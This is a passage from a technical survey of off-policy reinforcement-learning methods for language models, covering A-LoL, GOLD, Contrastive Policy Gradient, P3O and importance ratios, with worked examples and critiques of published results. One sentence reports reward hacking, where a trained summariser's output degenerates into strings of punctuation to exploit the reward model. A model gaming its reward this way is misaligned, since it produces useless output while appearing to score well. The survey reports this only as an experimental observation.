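GRPO's division partly counteracts a small spread in scores. In the last row of the table, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.005 raises the gradient from 0.0025 to 0.5, the same as for scores of 1 and 0. The increase is useful if the 0.01 difference in scores is real and harmful if it is an error, but the division has the same effect in both cases.

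*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRPOVI, which aims to speed up GRPO by spreading out the rewards before the advantages are computed. GRPOVI adjusts the rewards to have the largest possible variance while staying within fixed bounds, keeping the same average and not reversing the order of any two completions. Both the average and the variance weight each completion by its probability under the reference policy. The adjusted rewards take at most three values: the upper bound, the lower bound and one in between.

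In tests on UltraFeedback with Pythia as the policy and groups of eight, GRPOVI reached a higher ArmoRM score than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps, on average over four runs. This was true with both of the preference reward models tested. No people judged the outputs.

The larger variance can hardly be the direct reason, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation afterwards. Suppose four equally likely completions score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, with bounds of 0 and 1. GRPOVI changes the scores to 1, 1, 0 and 0, which raises their variance fiftyfold. The GRPO advantages change from 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 to 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their average square is 1 in both cases, but the two middle completions, which the reward model scored equally, now receive opposite updates. Which one becomes more likely depends only on the order in which the program sorted them.

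## A-LoL, which trains on fixed data with importance weights

PPO, ReMax, RLOO and GRPO all need the policy to generate new completions throughout training. Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL (A-LoL) instead trains on existing text, such as the answers in a preference dataset, after a reward model has scored it. *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) treats each answer as a single action and uses importance ratios to correct for the answer having come from another policy. In the paper's main experiment, training on fixed data took about a day on two GPUs, while PPO took about six days.

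### The gradient and its two approximations

Let π_ref be the reference policy, here a model already fine-tuned on the same dataset. If the completions came from π_ref, importance sampling would give the gradient of the current policy's expected reward as

∇J = E_{y∼π_ref}[ r(x, y) ρ ∇log π(y | x) ], where ρ = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)

A-LoL replaces the reward with an advantage,

A(x, y) = r(x, y) − V_ref(x)

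where V_ref(x) is the average score of the reference policy's own completions of x. The update for one completion is then A ρ ∇log π(y | x), which is an ordinary supervised update multiplied by two numbers. Baheti and colleagues compare it to running PPO on one batch that never gets replaced.

The first approximation is to treat the dataset as samples from π_ref, because π_ref learned to imitate it. The match was rough in the main experiment, where a 52-billion-parameter model had written the answers and annotators had picked the better one of each pair. On the test set, the preferred answers scored 50.3 on average, and those of the 7-billion-parameter reference policy scored 44.7. The ratio therefore has the wrong denominator. It should be the probability of each answer under the process that produced it, which is unknown. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a tutorial,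 points out that importance sampling assumes a known data-collecting policy. It adds that in practice the method supports a couple of gradient steps on old data, not training on fixed data alone, whereas A-LoL took about 6,000 steps.

The second approximation is that the advantage measures a completion against the frozen reference policy instead of the current one. This does little harm by itself, because with exact ratios an outdated baseline only adds variance. But A-LoL also uses V_ref to decide which completions to discard, so errors in V_ref can make it discard the wrong ones.

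### A value head in place of a critic

To estimate V_ref, A-LoL adds a value head to the frozen reference policy. This small network, with one attention layer and one ordinary layer, maps the policy's internal representation of the prompt to one number. Its training data were 280 validation prompts, each with one completion generated by the reference policy and scored by the reward model. Training the head took about ten minutes, and computing advantages for all 143,000 training examples took another four hours.

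The head takes much less compute than PPO's critic because it never evaluates a partial completion and doesn't have to be updated as the policy changes. But 280 single scores are very little data for training a predictor that is then applied to 143,000 examples.

When a dataset has several completions for each prompt, even this small network is unnecessary. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes RLOO's leave-one-out advantage from stored completions generated by an unknown policy.

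### Training only on positive advantages

A-LoL discards every completion whose advantage is negative. In the main experiment, this removed about 46,000 of the 143,000 preferred answers. A-LoL also never used the rejected answers, so it trained on about a third of the completions in the dataset.

The filter removed a lot of bad text. Baheti and colleagues read the 50 preferred answers with the lowest advantages and found that 26 were offensive or gave malicious advice, two contained inappropriate opinions, and the rest were poor quality. An annotator who has to choose between two bad answers still marks one as preferred, and supervised fine-tuning would train the model to imitate it.

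However, a policy gradient also learns from bad completions. Suppose a policy gives three completions probability 1/3 each and has a separate parameter, a logit, for each one. The expected score is 0.5. If the policy is still identical to the reference, all ratios are 1, and the average updates are:

| Completion | Score | Update with all three | Update without negative advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
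| First | 1 | +0.17 | +0.11 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Third | 0 | −0.17 | −0.06 |

The full gradient moves probability from the worst completion to the best. Without the negative example, the worst completion loses only as much probability as the average one, because both lose it just by not being the best. The policy therefore gets no specific information about what to avoid. RAFT, which performed worse than RLOO, has the same limitation.

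Baheti and colleagues found in an ablation that removing the negative examples helped. Clipping may be part of the reason. With an exact ratio, the weight of a bad completion shrinks towards zero as the policy stops producing it. A-LoL's clipping keeps the weight at 0.1 or more, so training would keep lowering the probability of completions that the policy no longer produces. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a later method, keeps the negative examples.

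A more recent comparison is inconclusive. In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to negotiate, using scores from a language-model judge. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, they applied either A-LoL or a clipped method that also learns from negative advantages. The clipped method did better by 5 to 20 points out of 100 in three of four domains, and worse by 5 in the fourth. Each domain had only 20 test scenarios, with standard deviations of 25 to 50 points, so chance could explain any of these differences.

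A-LoL also favours high advantages more strongly than its formula alone would, because it samples training examples in proportion to their advantage and then multiplies the update by the advantage. A completion with twice the advantage therefore has four times the influence. Sampling this way worked better than sampling uniformly, but it is another departure from the policy gradient.

### Four ways of handling the ratio

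Baheti and colleagues tested four versions of the update:

| Version | Name in the paper | Treatment of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No ratio | A-LoL (ref. free) | ρ set to 1 |
| Sequence ratio | A-LoL | one clipped ratio for the whole completion |
| Token ratios | A-LoL sequence | one clipped ratio for each token |
| KL penalty | A-LoL KL | no ratio, but a penalty for leaving the reference policy |

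The first three are identical at the start of training, when every ratio is 1, and diverge as the policy moves away from the reference.

The clipping range was 0.1 to 1.9. A 40-token completion leaves this range if its tokens become on average 1.6% more likely or 5.6% less likely, and 66% of the sequence ratios were above the upper limit and 23% below the lower one. For nearly nine completions in ten, the weight was either 1.9 or 0.1, depending mainly on whether the policy had made the completion more or less likely. Clipping was still necessary, because without it the loss soon stopped being a valid number. Most token ratios kept their actual values, since 19% were above the range and 5% below it. But as in PPO, token ratios don't correct for the text before each token.

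Unlike PPO's clipping, A-LoL's clipping never stops an update, because the clipped ratio is only a multiplier. A completion whose ratio is above the limit still receives updates, with weight 1.9.

Clipping the ratio and discarding completions with negative advantage undermine the claim that the ratio corrects for old data. Suppose two completions have scores 1 and 0, and the reference policy picks the better one only 10% of the time, while the current policy picks it half the time. The ratios are 5 and 0.56, and weighting the old data by them gives the correct average gradient, 0.25. Clipping the 5 to 1.9 reduces the average to 0.11 if the baseline is the reference policy's expected score of 0.1. Discarding the second completion, whose advantage is negative, reduces it further to 0.086. The update still has the right direction in this example, but it is only about a third of the correct size.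 The theory behind importance sampling therefore gives little assurance about A-LoL as trained, and the case for the ratio has to rest on experiments.

The KL version has a different problem. In the printed formula, the gradient of the penalty is β ∇log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. Since π_ref is fixed, this equals β ∇log π(y | x), and the whole update becomes (A − β) ∇log π(y | x). This subtracts β from every advantage, however far the policy has drifted, and makes completions with an advantage between 0 and β less likely. A real KL penalty would average over completions from the current policy, which fixed data doesn't supply. This may be why the KL version was unstable. Its validation reward dropped late in the main experiment, and it degenerated completely on a commonsense reasoning task.

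### GOLD and later weighted fine-tuning

Pang and He (2020) introduced GOLD, A-LoL's token-level predecessor, in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*. GOLD starts from the same importance-sampled gradient but treats each token as an action. The exact weight for a token is the product of all the ratios up to that point. Pang and He found that training with this product converged slowly and was sensitive to settings, so they kept only the token's own ratio. They didn't know the probabilities under which people had written the reference texts, so they replaced the denominator with a constant, which leaves the policy's own probability of the token as the weight.

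In GOLD, a token with probability 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with probability 0.1 from the first step, whereas A-LoL's ratio starts at 1 for both. GOLD therefore concentrates on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Like A-LoL, GOLD avoids negative examples, and it does so by keeping returns from going below zero.

Pang and He rewarded the model for text that a supervised model considered likely, without human preferences or a checker. On question generation with the pre-trained model BART, GOLD raised the BLEU score from 20.7 to 22.0, and raters preferred its questions 38% of the time, against 28.5% for supervised training. But the models gave some of the reference texts much lower probability. Pang and He accept this loss of coverage in exchange for more reliable output.

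Papers in 2025 used similar weights to improve supervised fine-tuning. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains the connection when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Since ρ is at least 1 + log ρ, fine-tuning on correct answers alone maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact when ρ = 1 and loosens as the policy moves away from the reference. iw-SFT tightens the bound by restoring ρ as a weight, which is clipped to between 0.2 and 1.8 in the experiments of *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025). This makes iw-SFT close to A-LoL with all advantages equal to 1. DFT, introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), weights each token by the policy's own probability, as GOLD does.

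### The Helpful and Harmless test

The main experiment used LLaMA-7B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. A 1.4-billion-parameter preference reward model provided the training scores, and a larger one from the same developers evaluated responses to 8,200 test prompts. The table gives averages over three random seeds where available.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean length, tokens |
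|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 44.7 | 51 |
| Further supervised fine-tuning | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 43 |
| Reward as weight, no ratio | 54.8 ± 0.4 | 43 |
| Reward as weight, sequence ratio | 55.1 ± 0.6 | 39 |
| A-LoL, no ratio | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 41 |
| A-LoL, sequence ratio | 57.3 ± 0.3 | 42 |
| A-LoL, token ratios | 57.6 ± 0.5 | 40 |
| A-LoL, KL penalty | 57.9 ± 0.3 | 44 |
| DPO | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 67 |
| PPO | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 17 |

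These are 2023 models, and their scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the table still shows how much each part of A-LoL contributed. Further supervised training on the preferred answers accounts for 7.2 points of the gain over the reference policy, more than all the other parts together. Weighting by reward adds 2.9 points. Switching from rewards to advantages, which discards the third of the examples with negative advantages, adds 1.6 points without an importance ratio and 2.2 with one.

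The ratio adds about one point to A-LoL, 0.9 for the sequence version and 1.2 for the token version. It adds 0.3 when rewards are used as weights. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 0.9 gain is a little over two standard errors, which is weak evidence from three seeds. Baheti and colleagues' other tasks, which used classifiers as rewards, give some support. Token ratios did at least as well as the sequence ratio, which did at least as well as no ratio, though the differences were usually tiny. A small benefit seems likely. But the KL version, which uses no ratio, had the highest reward of the four, so the results don't show that the benefit comes from correcting for the data's origin.

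People and GPT-4 also compared three of the A-LoL versions and DPO with the dataset's preferred answers. The human results, by majority of three annotators, were:

| Method | Safer, % | Safety comparisons | More helpful, % | Helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-LoL, sequence ratio | 46.7 | 45 | 53.5 | 127 |
| A-LoL, token ratios | 63.3 | 49 | 49.3 | 134 |
| A-LoL, KL penalty | 53.5 | 43 | 48.9 | 137 |
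| DPO | 53.5 | 43 | 47.8 | 138 |

With fewer than 50 safety comparisons per method, each percentage has a standard error of about seven points, so the token version's lead over DPO could easily be chance. In the clearest human result, annotators judged DPO less helpful than the dataset's answer 43% of the time, compared with 31% for A-LoL with a sequence ratio. GPT-4 also found A-LoL more helpful than DPO. DPO's higher reward may therefore partly reflect a reward model that scored its long and often repetitive answers too highly. Neither the annotators nor GPT-4 rated the version without a ratio, so these comparisons provide no evidence on whether the ratio helps.

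PPO's low score is even weaker evidence for a general conclusion. Its answers averaged 17 tokens, and many of the published examples are variants of "I'm sorry, I don't understand." Such answers are useless as advice but safe, and PPO matched A-LoL on the harmlessness prompts. In Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO run on the same dialogues, answers collapsed to almost the same length.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) used the same dialogues and evaluation model as Baheti and colleagues, but with the slightly newer Llama-2-7B. Its DPO model scored 61.1, close to their 58.6, but its PPO model scored 71.8. The PPO run used batches of 512 completions, λ = 1 and normalised advantages. Baheti and colleagues used batches of 16 and report that 128 worked less well. Batch size can't explain the whole gap, because the 2024 study's simplest PPO, with batches of 64 and no normalisation,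 still scored 70.6. A-LoL beat a PPO run that had gone wrong, and its advantage over a well-tuned one is unproven.

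## Contrastive Policy Gradient, which trains on off-policy data without importance weights

A-LoL corrects for old data with importance ratios, but it has to clip most of them, and the probabilities that belong in the denominator are unknown. The ratios are unnecessary if the update converges to the best policy regardless of where the data came from. *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) builds such an update from pairs of scored completions, using a property of the KL penalty.

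### The KL-shaped reward is constant at the optimum

For a single prompt, training maximises J, the average of the KL-shaped reward r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own completions. Define a policy π* that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the score:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The number Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all completions, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

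J = β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. Taking the logarithm of its definition gives

r(x, y) − β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] = β log Z(x)

The left side is the KL-shaped reward under the optimal policy, and the right side does not depend on y, so all completions of a prompt have the same KL-shaped reward. The KL term lowers the reward of good completions, which have become more likely, and raises that of poor ones, which have become less likely, by exactly enough to cancel the difference in score. If one completion still had a higher KL-shaped reward than another, moving a little probability from the other to it would raise J.

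Suppose two completions have scores 1 and 0, β is 1, and the reference policy gives each completion probability 0.5. The optimal policy picks the first with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. The first completion's KL-shaped reward is 1 − log(0.731/0.5) = 0.62, and the second's is 0 − log(0.269/0.5) = 0.62.

Nothing like this holds without a KL penalty. The optimum then puts all the probability on the best completion, and the other completions still have lower rewards.

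### From the constant to a loss

One could train a policy by pushing every KL-shaped reward towards β log Z(x), but Z(x) is a sum over all possible completions. Taking the difference between two completions of the same prompt cancels it. Contrastive Policy Gradient therefore minimises

( R₁ − R₂ )²

where R₁ and R₂ are the KL-shaped rewards of completions y₁ and y₂. The gradient of R₁ is −β ∇log π(y₁ | x), so a step of gradient descent follows, up to a constant factor,

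(R₁ − R₂) ∇log π(y₁ | x) + (R₂ − R₁) ∇log π(y₂ | x)

This looks like a policy gradient in which each completion's baseline is the KL-shaped reward of the other completion in its pair. Averaged over the dataset, this baseline is the mean KL-shaped reward of the dataset's completions, whereas the usual baseline is the mean over the policy's own completions.

The method doesn't use the probabilities with which y₁ and y₂ were generated, so the completions can come from people, other models or earlier versions of the policy. Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that π* is the only minimiser if the dataset's distribution and the reference policy give positive probability to the same completions. The proportions of the data change how much each pair counts, but every pair contributes zero at π*. If the network can't represent π* exactly, training has to trade off errors between pairs, and the proportions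 then affect the resulting policy.

The trainer can score a fixed dataset once and then proceed as in DPO, with a policy in training and a frozen reference policy. But it must recompute the KL part of R₁ and R₂ as the policy changes. Computing R₁ and R₂ once per batch and holding them fixed, as PPO does with its advantages, would break the method because the stored rewards would never become equal.

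### A lopsided dataset

In the example with scores 1 and 0, suppose that 90% of the completions in the dataset are copies of the first. Let p be the probability that the current policy picks the first, and let the policy's only parameter be the log-odds of that choice. Two completions drawn from this dataset differ 18% of the time, and only pairs that differ produce an update. With the factor of ½ from the leave-one-out formula, the average pairwise update is 0.09(R₁ − R₂). The true gradient is p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂).

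| Current p | R₁ | R₂ | True gradient | Pairwise update | Same data, baseline zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.731 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.818 | 0.51 | 1.01 | −0.075 | −0.045 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 1.61 | −0.108 | −0.108 | −0.108 |

The pairwise update correctly reaches zero at 0.731. With a baseline of zero, the update is still positive there and training stops at 0.818, because both KL-shaped rewards are positive and the data contain nine copies of the first completion for every copy of the second. If the proportions were reversed, training would still stop at 0.731 with the pairwise update, but at 0.541 with a baseline of zero.

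In the last row the policy matches the data, so training is on-policy. All three updates then agree, since any baseline is valid.

### IPO and leave-one-out as special cases

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed as an alternative to DPO, trains on preference pairs without scores. If one replaces the two scores in the pairwise loss with ¼ for the preferred completion and −¼ for the rejected one, their difference is ½ and the loss becomes

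( ½ − β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] + β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )²

which is IPO's. The methods thus differ in how far apart they try to push the two log ratios, log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], of a pair:

| Method | Target gap between the log ratios | At β = 0.1, scores differ by 0.02 | At β = 0.1, scores differ by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one label per pair | no finite target | unlimited | unlimited |
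| IPO | 1/(2β) | 5 | 5 |
| Contrastive Policy Gradient | (r₁ − r₂)/β | 0.2 | 20 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, unless the same pair also appears with the opposite label. IPO has a finite target, but it is the same for a near-tie and a clear win. The contrastive loss uses the size of the difference in scores, which is useful when the scores are accurate. When they come from a reward model, the difference includes that model's errors.

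If both completions are sampled from the current policy, the pairwise update is identical to RLOO's gradient with k = 2 for every sampled pair. Flet-Berliac and colleagues conclude that RLOO's gradient is safe to use on old data. This is true if the reward includes the KL penalty and the penalty is recomputed at every step, but not if the penalty is dropped.

### Three arms and a bad dataset

Flet-Berliac and colleagues first tested the method on a bandit problem with three actions, or arms, whose rewards are 2.5, 2 and 1. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy chooses them with probabilities 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The worst arm made up 70% of the first members of the 10,000 training pairs and 90% of the second members. Regret is how far a policy's J falls below the optimum, and the uniform starting policy has a regret of 0.29.

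Contrastive Policy Gradient reduced the regret to zero. On the same data, an ordinary policy gradient without a baseline made the policy worse than it was at the start. All the rewards are positive, so this update raises the probability of whatever is common in the data, which here is the worst arm.

IPO improved on the starting policy but converged to the wrong probabilities. According to the paper, IPO maximises the chance of beating an action drawn from the second data distribution. That chance is about 0.79, 0.70 and 0.47 for the three arms. These values are much closer together than the true rewards, so a policy trained on them spreads its choices too evenly.

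The policy gradient with a value baseline also converged to a biased solution. The paper presents this as evidence that only the contrastive baseline works, but its value baseline, as printed, is the policy's expected reward without the KL penalty. At the optimum, this baseline is 2.32, while every arm's KL-shaped reward is 2.13. With the penalty included, the baseline would also have been 2.13, and the update would have been zero at the optimum.

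In the same problem, the KL penalty keeps the policy from converging on the second-best arm. The first pairwise update raises that arm's logit slightly more than the best arm's, by 0.208 against 0.195 times the learning rate, because the second-best arm is more common in the data. Without the penalty, plain gradient steps would repeat this update forever. The penalty later corrects the imbalance, since an arm's KL-shaped reward falls as the arm becomes more likely.

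### Summaries from a fixed dataset

For their main language-model experiment, Flet-Berliac and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Reddit summarisation data. They treated the scores of a reward model trained on the human comparisons as the true reward. This model predicted the human preference with 72.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. They trained for two passes over the fixed preference pairs and compared the method with DPO and IPO, using the same reward model to label the preferred summary in each pair.

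They tried six values of β for each method, chose the one with the highest final reward, and repeated those runs with 1,024 test prompts per evaluation:

| Method | Values of β tried | Best β | Rank by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Policy Gradient | 0.01 to 1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| IPO | 0.003 to 0.3 | 0.01 | 2 |
| DPO | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 | 3 |

The paper reports rewards only as plotted curves. The contrastive method's reward rose faster than that of the other two methods and stayed higher throughout. On the HH dialogues, again with a preference reward model, the contrastive method reached higher rewards at a lower KL divergence from the reference policy.

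This is fair evidence that the size of a score difference contains useful information that a binary label discards. It doesn't show that the summaries were better, since the same reward model supplied the training signal and scored the summaries. Some outputs showed signs of reward hacking after two passes. One published DPO summary ends in a long string of question and exclamation marks.

DPO's last place is less surprising than the paper suggests. In theory, DPO finds the same optimum if the labels are drawn at random, with win probabilities that depend on the difference in scores. Here the higher-scoring summary apparently always won. DPO's loss has no finite minimum for such labels, so even unlimited data would not have led it to π*.

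There are also reasons to doubt that training came near the theoretical optimum. At β = 0.06, a score difference of 1 requires a gap of 16.7 between the log ratios, which means that the probability ratio of the better summary to the worse one must be 17 million times what it was under the reference policy. At β = 0.01 the required gap is six times as large, and the reward dropped during training with no sign of a problem in the validation loss. The experiment included no online method, so it does not show how much reward is lost by never sampling from the policy.

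### P3O, which keeps the ratio

An earlier pairwise method takes the opposite approach to old data. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, start from the policy gradient with the expected reward as baseline and write that baseline as an average over a second completion. They then reweight both completions with importance ratios. Before clipping, the resulting method, P3O, has the update

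½ ρ₁ρ₂ (r₁ − r₂) [ ∇log π(y₁ | x) − ∇log π(y₂ | x) ]

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are whole-completion ratios of the current policy to the old one. In the lopsided example, with the KL penalty included in the rewards, the product ρ₁ρ₂ is p(1 − p)/0.09. Multiplying the pairwise update by this gives exactly the true gradient in the table.

The product of two ratios varies even more than a single ratio, so P3O generates fresh completions in a loop, as PPO does, and uses clipping. One version clips each completion's ratio separately. The other stops updating a pair once the log of π(y₁ | x)/π(y₂ | x) has moved by more than ε in the direction that the scores favour. The second version gave more reward for the same KL divergence.

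Wu and colleagues tested P3O with preference reward models on the Reddit summaries and the HH dialogues. On the dialogues, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time. It preferred an online version of DPO to P3O only 45.4% of the time, although the reward model scored the two almost the same. On the summaries, online DPO needed a KL divergence 25% higher than P3O's to reach the same reward.

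The P3O paper attributes part of PPO's trouble to the arbitrary zero point of preference rewards. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt leaves P3O's update unchanged, but it changes PPO's update until the critic has learned the constant. The proof assumes that the critic starts from the same weights with and without the constant. A critic initialised from the reward model, as in InstructGPT, may already include the constant.

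### Two ways to keep the optimum in place

P3O and Contrastive Policy Gradient turn out to represent the only two options for a large class of methods. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, consider every update of the form

w(x, y) A(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)

averaged over data from some behaviour policy μ. Here w is any weight, and A is the reward, with or without a KL penalty, minus a baseline that depends on the prompt. They call an update consistent if it is zero on average when the policy is already optimal. Their theorem gives necessary conditions for this, which apply at the optimal policy:

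- Without a KL penalty, w must be proportional to the whole-completion importance ratio π*(y | x)/μ(y | x), except where the reward happens to equal the baseline.
- With a KL penalty, either w must be proportional to that same ratio, or the baseline must equal β log Z(x).

If the probability of each completion can change independently, the gradients ∇log π(y | x) satisfy only one relation, which is that they average to zero under π. The average update at the optimum is therefore zero only if μ · w · A is proportional to π*. With a KL penalty, A at the optimum equals β log Z(x) minus the baseline for every completion. The weights w must then be proportional to π*/μ, unless A is zero, in which case the update is zero for any weights.

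Without the penalty, π* gives zero probability to every inferior completion, so w must also be zero for those whose reward differs from the baseline. A-LoL's clipped weights are at least 0.1 for the completions it keeps, so its main version does not satisfy the condition.

Consistency is weaker than unbiasedness, because a consistent update only has to agree with the true gradient at the optimum. In the lopsided example, at p = 0.5, the pairwise update is 0.09 but the true gradient is 0.25. In the three-arm problem, even the order of the first changes is wrong. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee that training will reach the optimum, but Contrastive Policy Gradient also follows the gradient of a loss whose only minimum, given enough data of the right kind, is π*.

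With more than two completions per prompt, the natural baseline is the group's mean KL-shaped reward. Cao and colleagues show that the resulting update minimises the variance of the KL-shaped reward within each prompt, and the squared pairwise loss is the two-completion case. GRPO's update is similar, but it keeps the KL term outside the advantage and divides by the standard deviation, so the result doesn't apply to GRPO as usually run. The result also requires that appending a token have only one possible outcome. If the model calls a tool whose answer varies, the KL-shaped reward is no longer constant along every path.

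### Estimating the constant directly

Instead of cancelling β log Z(x), one can estimate it before training. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, sampled 800 solutions to each programming problem from the reference policy and measured the success rate S. Their verifiable reward was 0 for a program that passed all tests and −1 otherwise, which gives

β log Z(x) = β log[ S + (1 − S) exp(−1/β) ]

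They chose β so that exp(−1/β) was 0.00001. For a problem that the reference policy solves 5% of the time, the optimal policy then makes each correct solution 20 times as likely and each wrong one about 5,000 times less likely. With a squared loss, the update is (R − β log Z) ∇log π(y | x), a policy gradient whose baseline stays fixed during training. This update requires neither a second completion nor a critic. The main experiments used a cross-entropy loss instead of the squared loss.

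Cohen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on competitive programming problems and compared the method with PPO. One run trained only on the model's own samples (online), and another took half its data from stored correct solutions, including some written by people and some by a larger model. Both runs beat PPO at solving a problem in at least one of ten attempts, and the half-offline run did best. PPO's score on this measure fell during training. With a single attempt, PPO did best, solving 8.4% of the problems, compared with 6.3% for the half-offline run and 6.0% for the online run.

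PPO used the same β and therefore had the same theoretical optimum, so the differences must come from how far each method had moved towards it and the path it took. Because Contrastive Policy Gradient can train on old data, the trainer sent new weights to the machines that generate completions only after every tenth batch, which made training 85% faster than PPO.

### What the data have to cover

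None of these losses can teach the policy about completions that are not in the data. If we add a third completion that never occurs in the dataset to the example with scores 1 and 0, and the reference policy is uniform, the pairwise loss is zero whenever the first completion is e times as likely as the second. A policy can therefore give the third completion a probability of 0.99, split the remaining 0.01 in this ratio, and have zero loss, however bad the third completion is.

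Cao and colleagues show that with n prompts in the dataset, the shortfall in J is at most of order √((1 + C)/n), leaving out factors for length and for the size of the policy class. The constant C measures how poorly the data cover the policies that training might produce, and the bound requires C to be finite even for the worst-covered policy.

For text, C is a sum of one term per token, each comparing the text up to that token under the policy and under the data. The last term compares whole completions, so C is at least as large as the variance of the whole-completion importance ratio for that policy. If the ratios of 40 tokens were independent, each with a variance of 0.1, their product would have a variance of about 44. The algorithm avoids multiplying by this ratio, which makes training much more stable, but its guarantee still gets worse with length for the same reason that importance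 sampling does. The guarantee is only an upper bound, so training may go much better than it suggests.

### Lowering and raising the baseline

A small change to the baseline gives some protection against gaps in the data. Asymmetric REINFORCE, which Arnal and colleagues introduced in 2025, subtracts a constant δ from the baseline. Their intuition was that another policy's failures are less worth learning from than its successes, and a lower baseline gives the successes more weight. Cao and colleagues analyse a version with a KL penalty and find a second effect. Lowering the baseline by δ adds

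δ ∇log π(y | x)

to the update for every completion, good or bad. This is supervised fine-tuning on the whole dataset with weight δ, and it pulls the policy towards the data.

Under the principle of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, a learner should assume the worst about actions it has little data on. The added term has this effect. In the example with the missing third completion, it drives that completion's probability to zero, whereas the pairwise loss alone left the probability undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove, under further assumptions about the policy class, that the modified training is equivalent to maximising J under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. The trained policy performs at least about as well as any policy that the data cover well, however badly they cover the rest.

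Lowering the baseline biases the policy towards the data. In the lopsided example with two completions, lowering it by 0.1 moves the resting point from 0.731 to 0.76, closer to the 90% share in the dataset. In theory, δ should therefore shrink as the dataset grows. For 10,000 prompts with two completions each, δ is 0.0025.

Raising the baseline reverses the sign of the added term and pushes the policy away from the data. With the baseline 0.1 too high, the resting point in the two-completion example falls to 0.68. In the example with a missing third completion, even a slightly raised baseline would keep moving probability to that unscored completion.

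This makes omitting the baseline particularly risky when training off-policy on preference rewards. The reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so with a baseline of zero the policy would imitate the data on prompts whose scores happen to be high and avoid it on prompts whose scores happen to be low, regardless of the data's quality.

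## Token-level and sequence-level importance ratios in online training

Contrastive Policy Gradient does not need importance ratios because its reward includes a KL penalty. Many online runs on maths and code omit that penalty. Without it, by Cao and colleagues' theorem, an off-policy update is zero at the optimum only if it weights each completion by its importance ratio. For a completion of several thousand tokens, this ratio is usually close to zero and occasionally enormous, so trainers use a less extreme weight and accept an error in the gradient.

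### How online training drifts off-policy

A policy that generates its own training data can still learn from another policy's text, partly because trainers make several updates from each batch. InstructGPT's training used eight, and *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes sixteen.

Sampling can also run ahead of updating. Long completions finish at very different times, so waiting for the last few would leave many machines idle. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes how the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T was trained without this wait. Once the finished completions reach a set number of tokens, the trainer updates the policy on them, and the new policy continues the unfinished ones. This made sampling about 2.5 times as fast and the whole training step about 1.5 times as fast, but a single completion may contain text from several versions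 of the policy.

Training is slightly off-policy even when each fresh batch is used for only one update, because most laboratories generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. The programs load the same weights but add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks (experts), because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies these routing changes as the main source of instability in such models. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the gap between the two programs was already noticeable before the first update and varied more at later tokens.

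MiniMax first noticed the problem when the reward would not rise. The two programs' token probabilities had a correlation of over 0.9. Computing the output layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation to over 0.99, and the reward then increased.

### Why the exact ratio fails for long completions

If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current policy than under the behaviour policy, the ratio for the completion is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each is 1% less likely, the ratio is about 0.00004. Real completions contain both kinds of token, but a product of many random factors still spreads widely. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, work out the case in which the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². After t tokens, the product has variance e^(tσ²) − 1. The table uses σ = 0.05, which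 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a few per cent:

| Tokens | Variance of the product | Median of the product | Standard deviation of the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.29 | 0.0016 |
| 10,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.000004 | 0.0005 |

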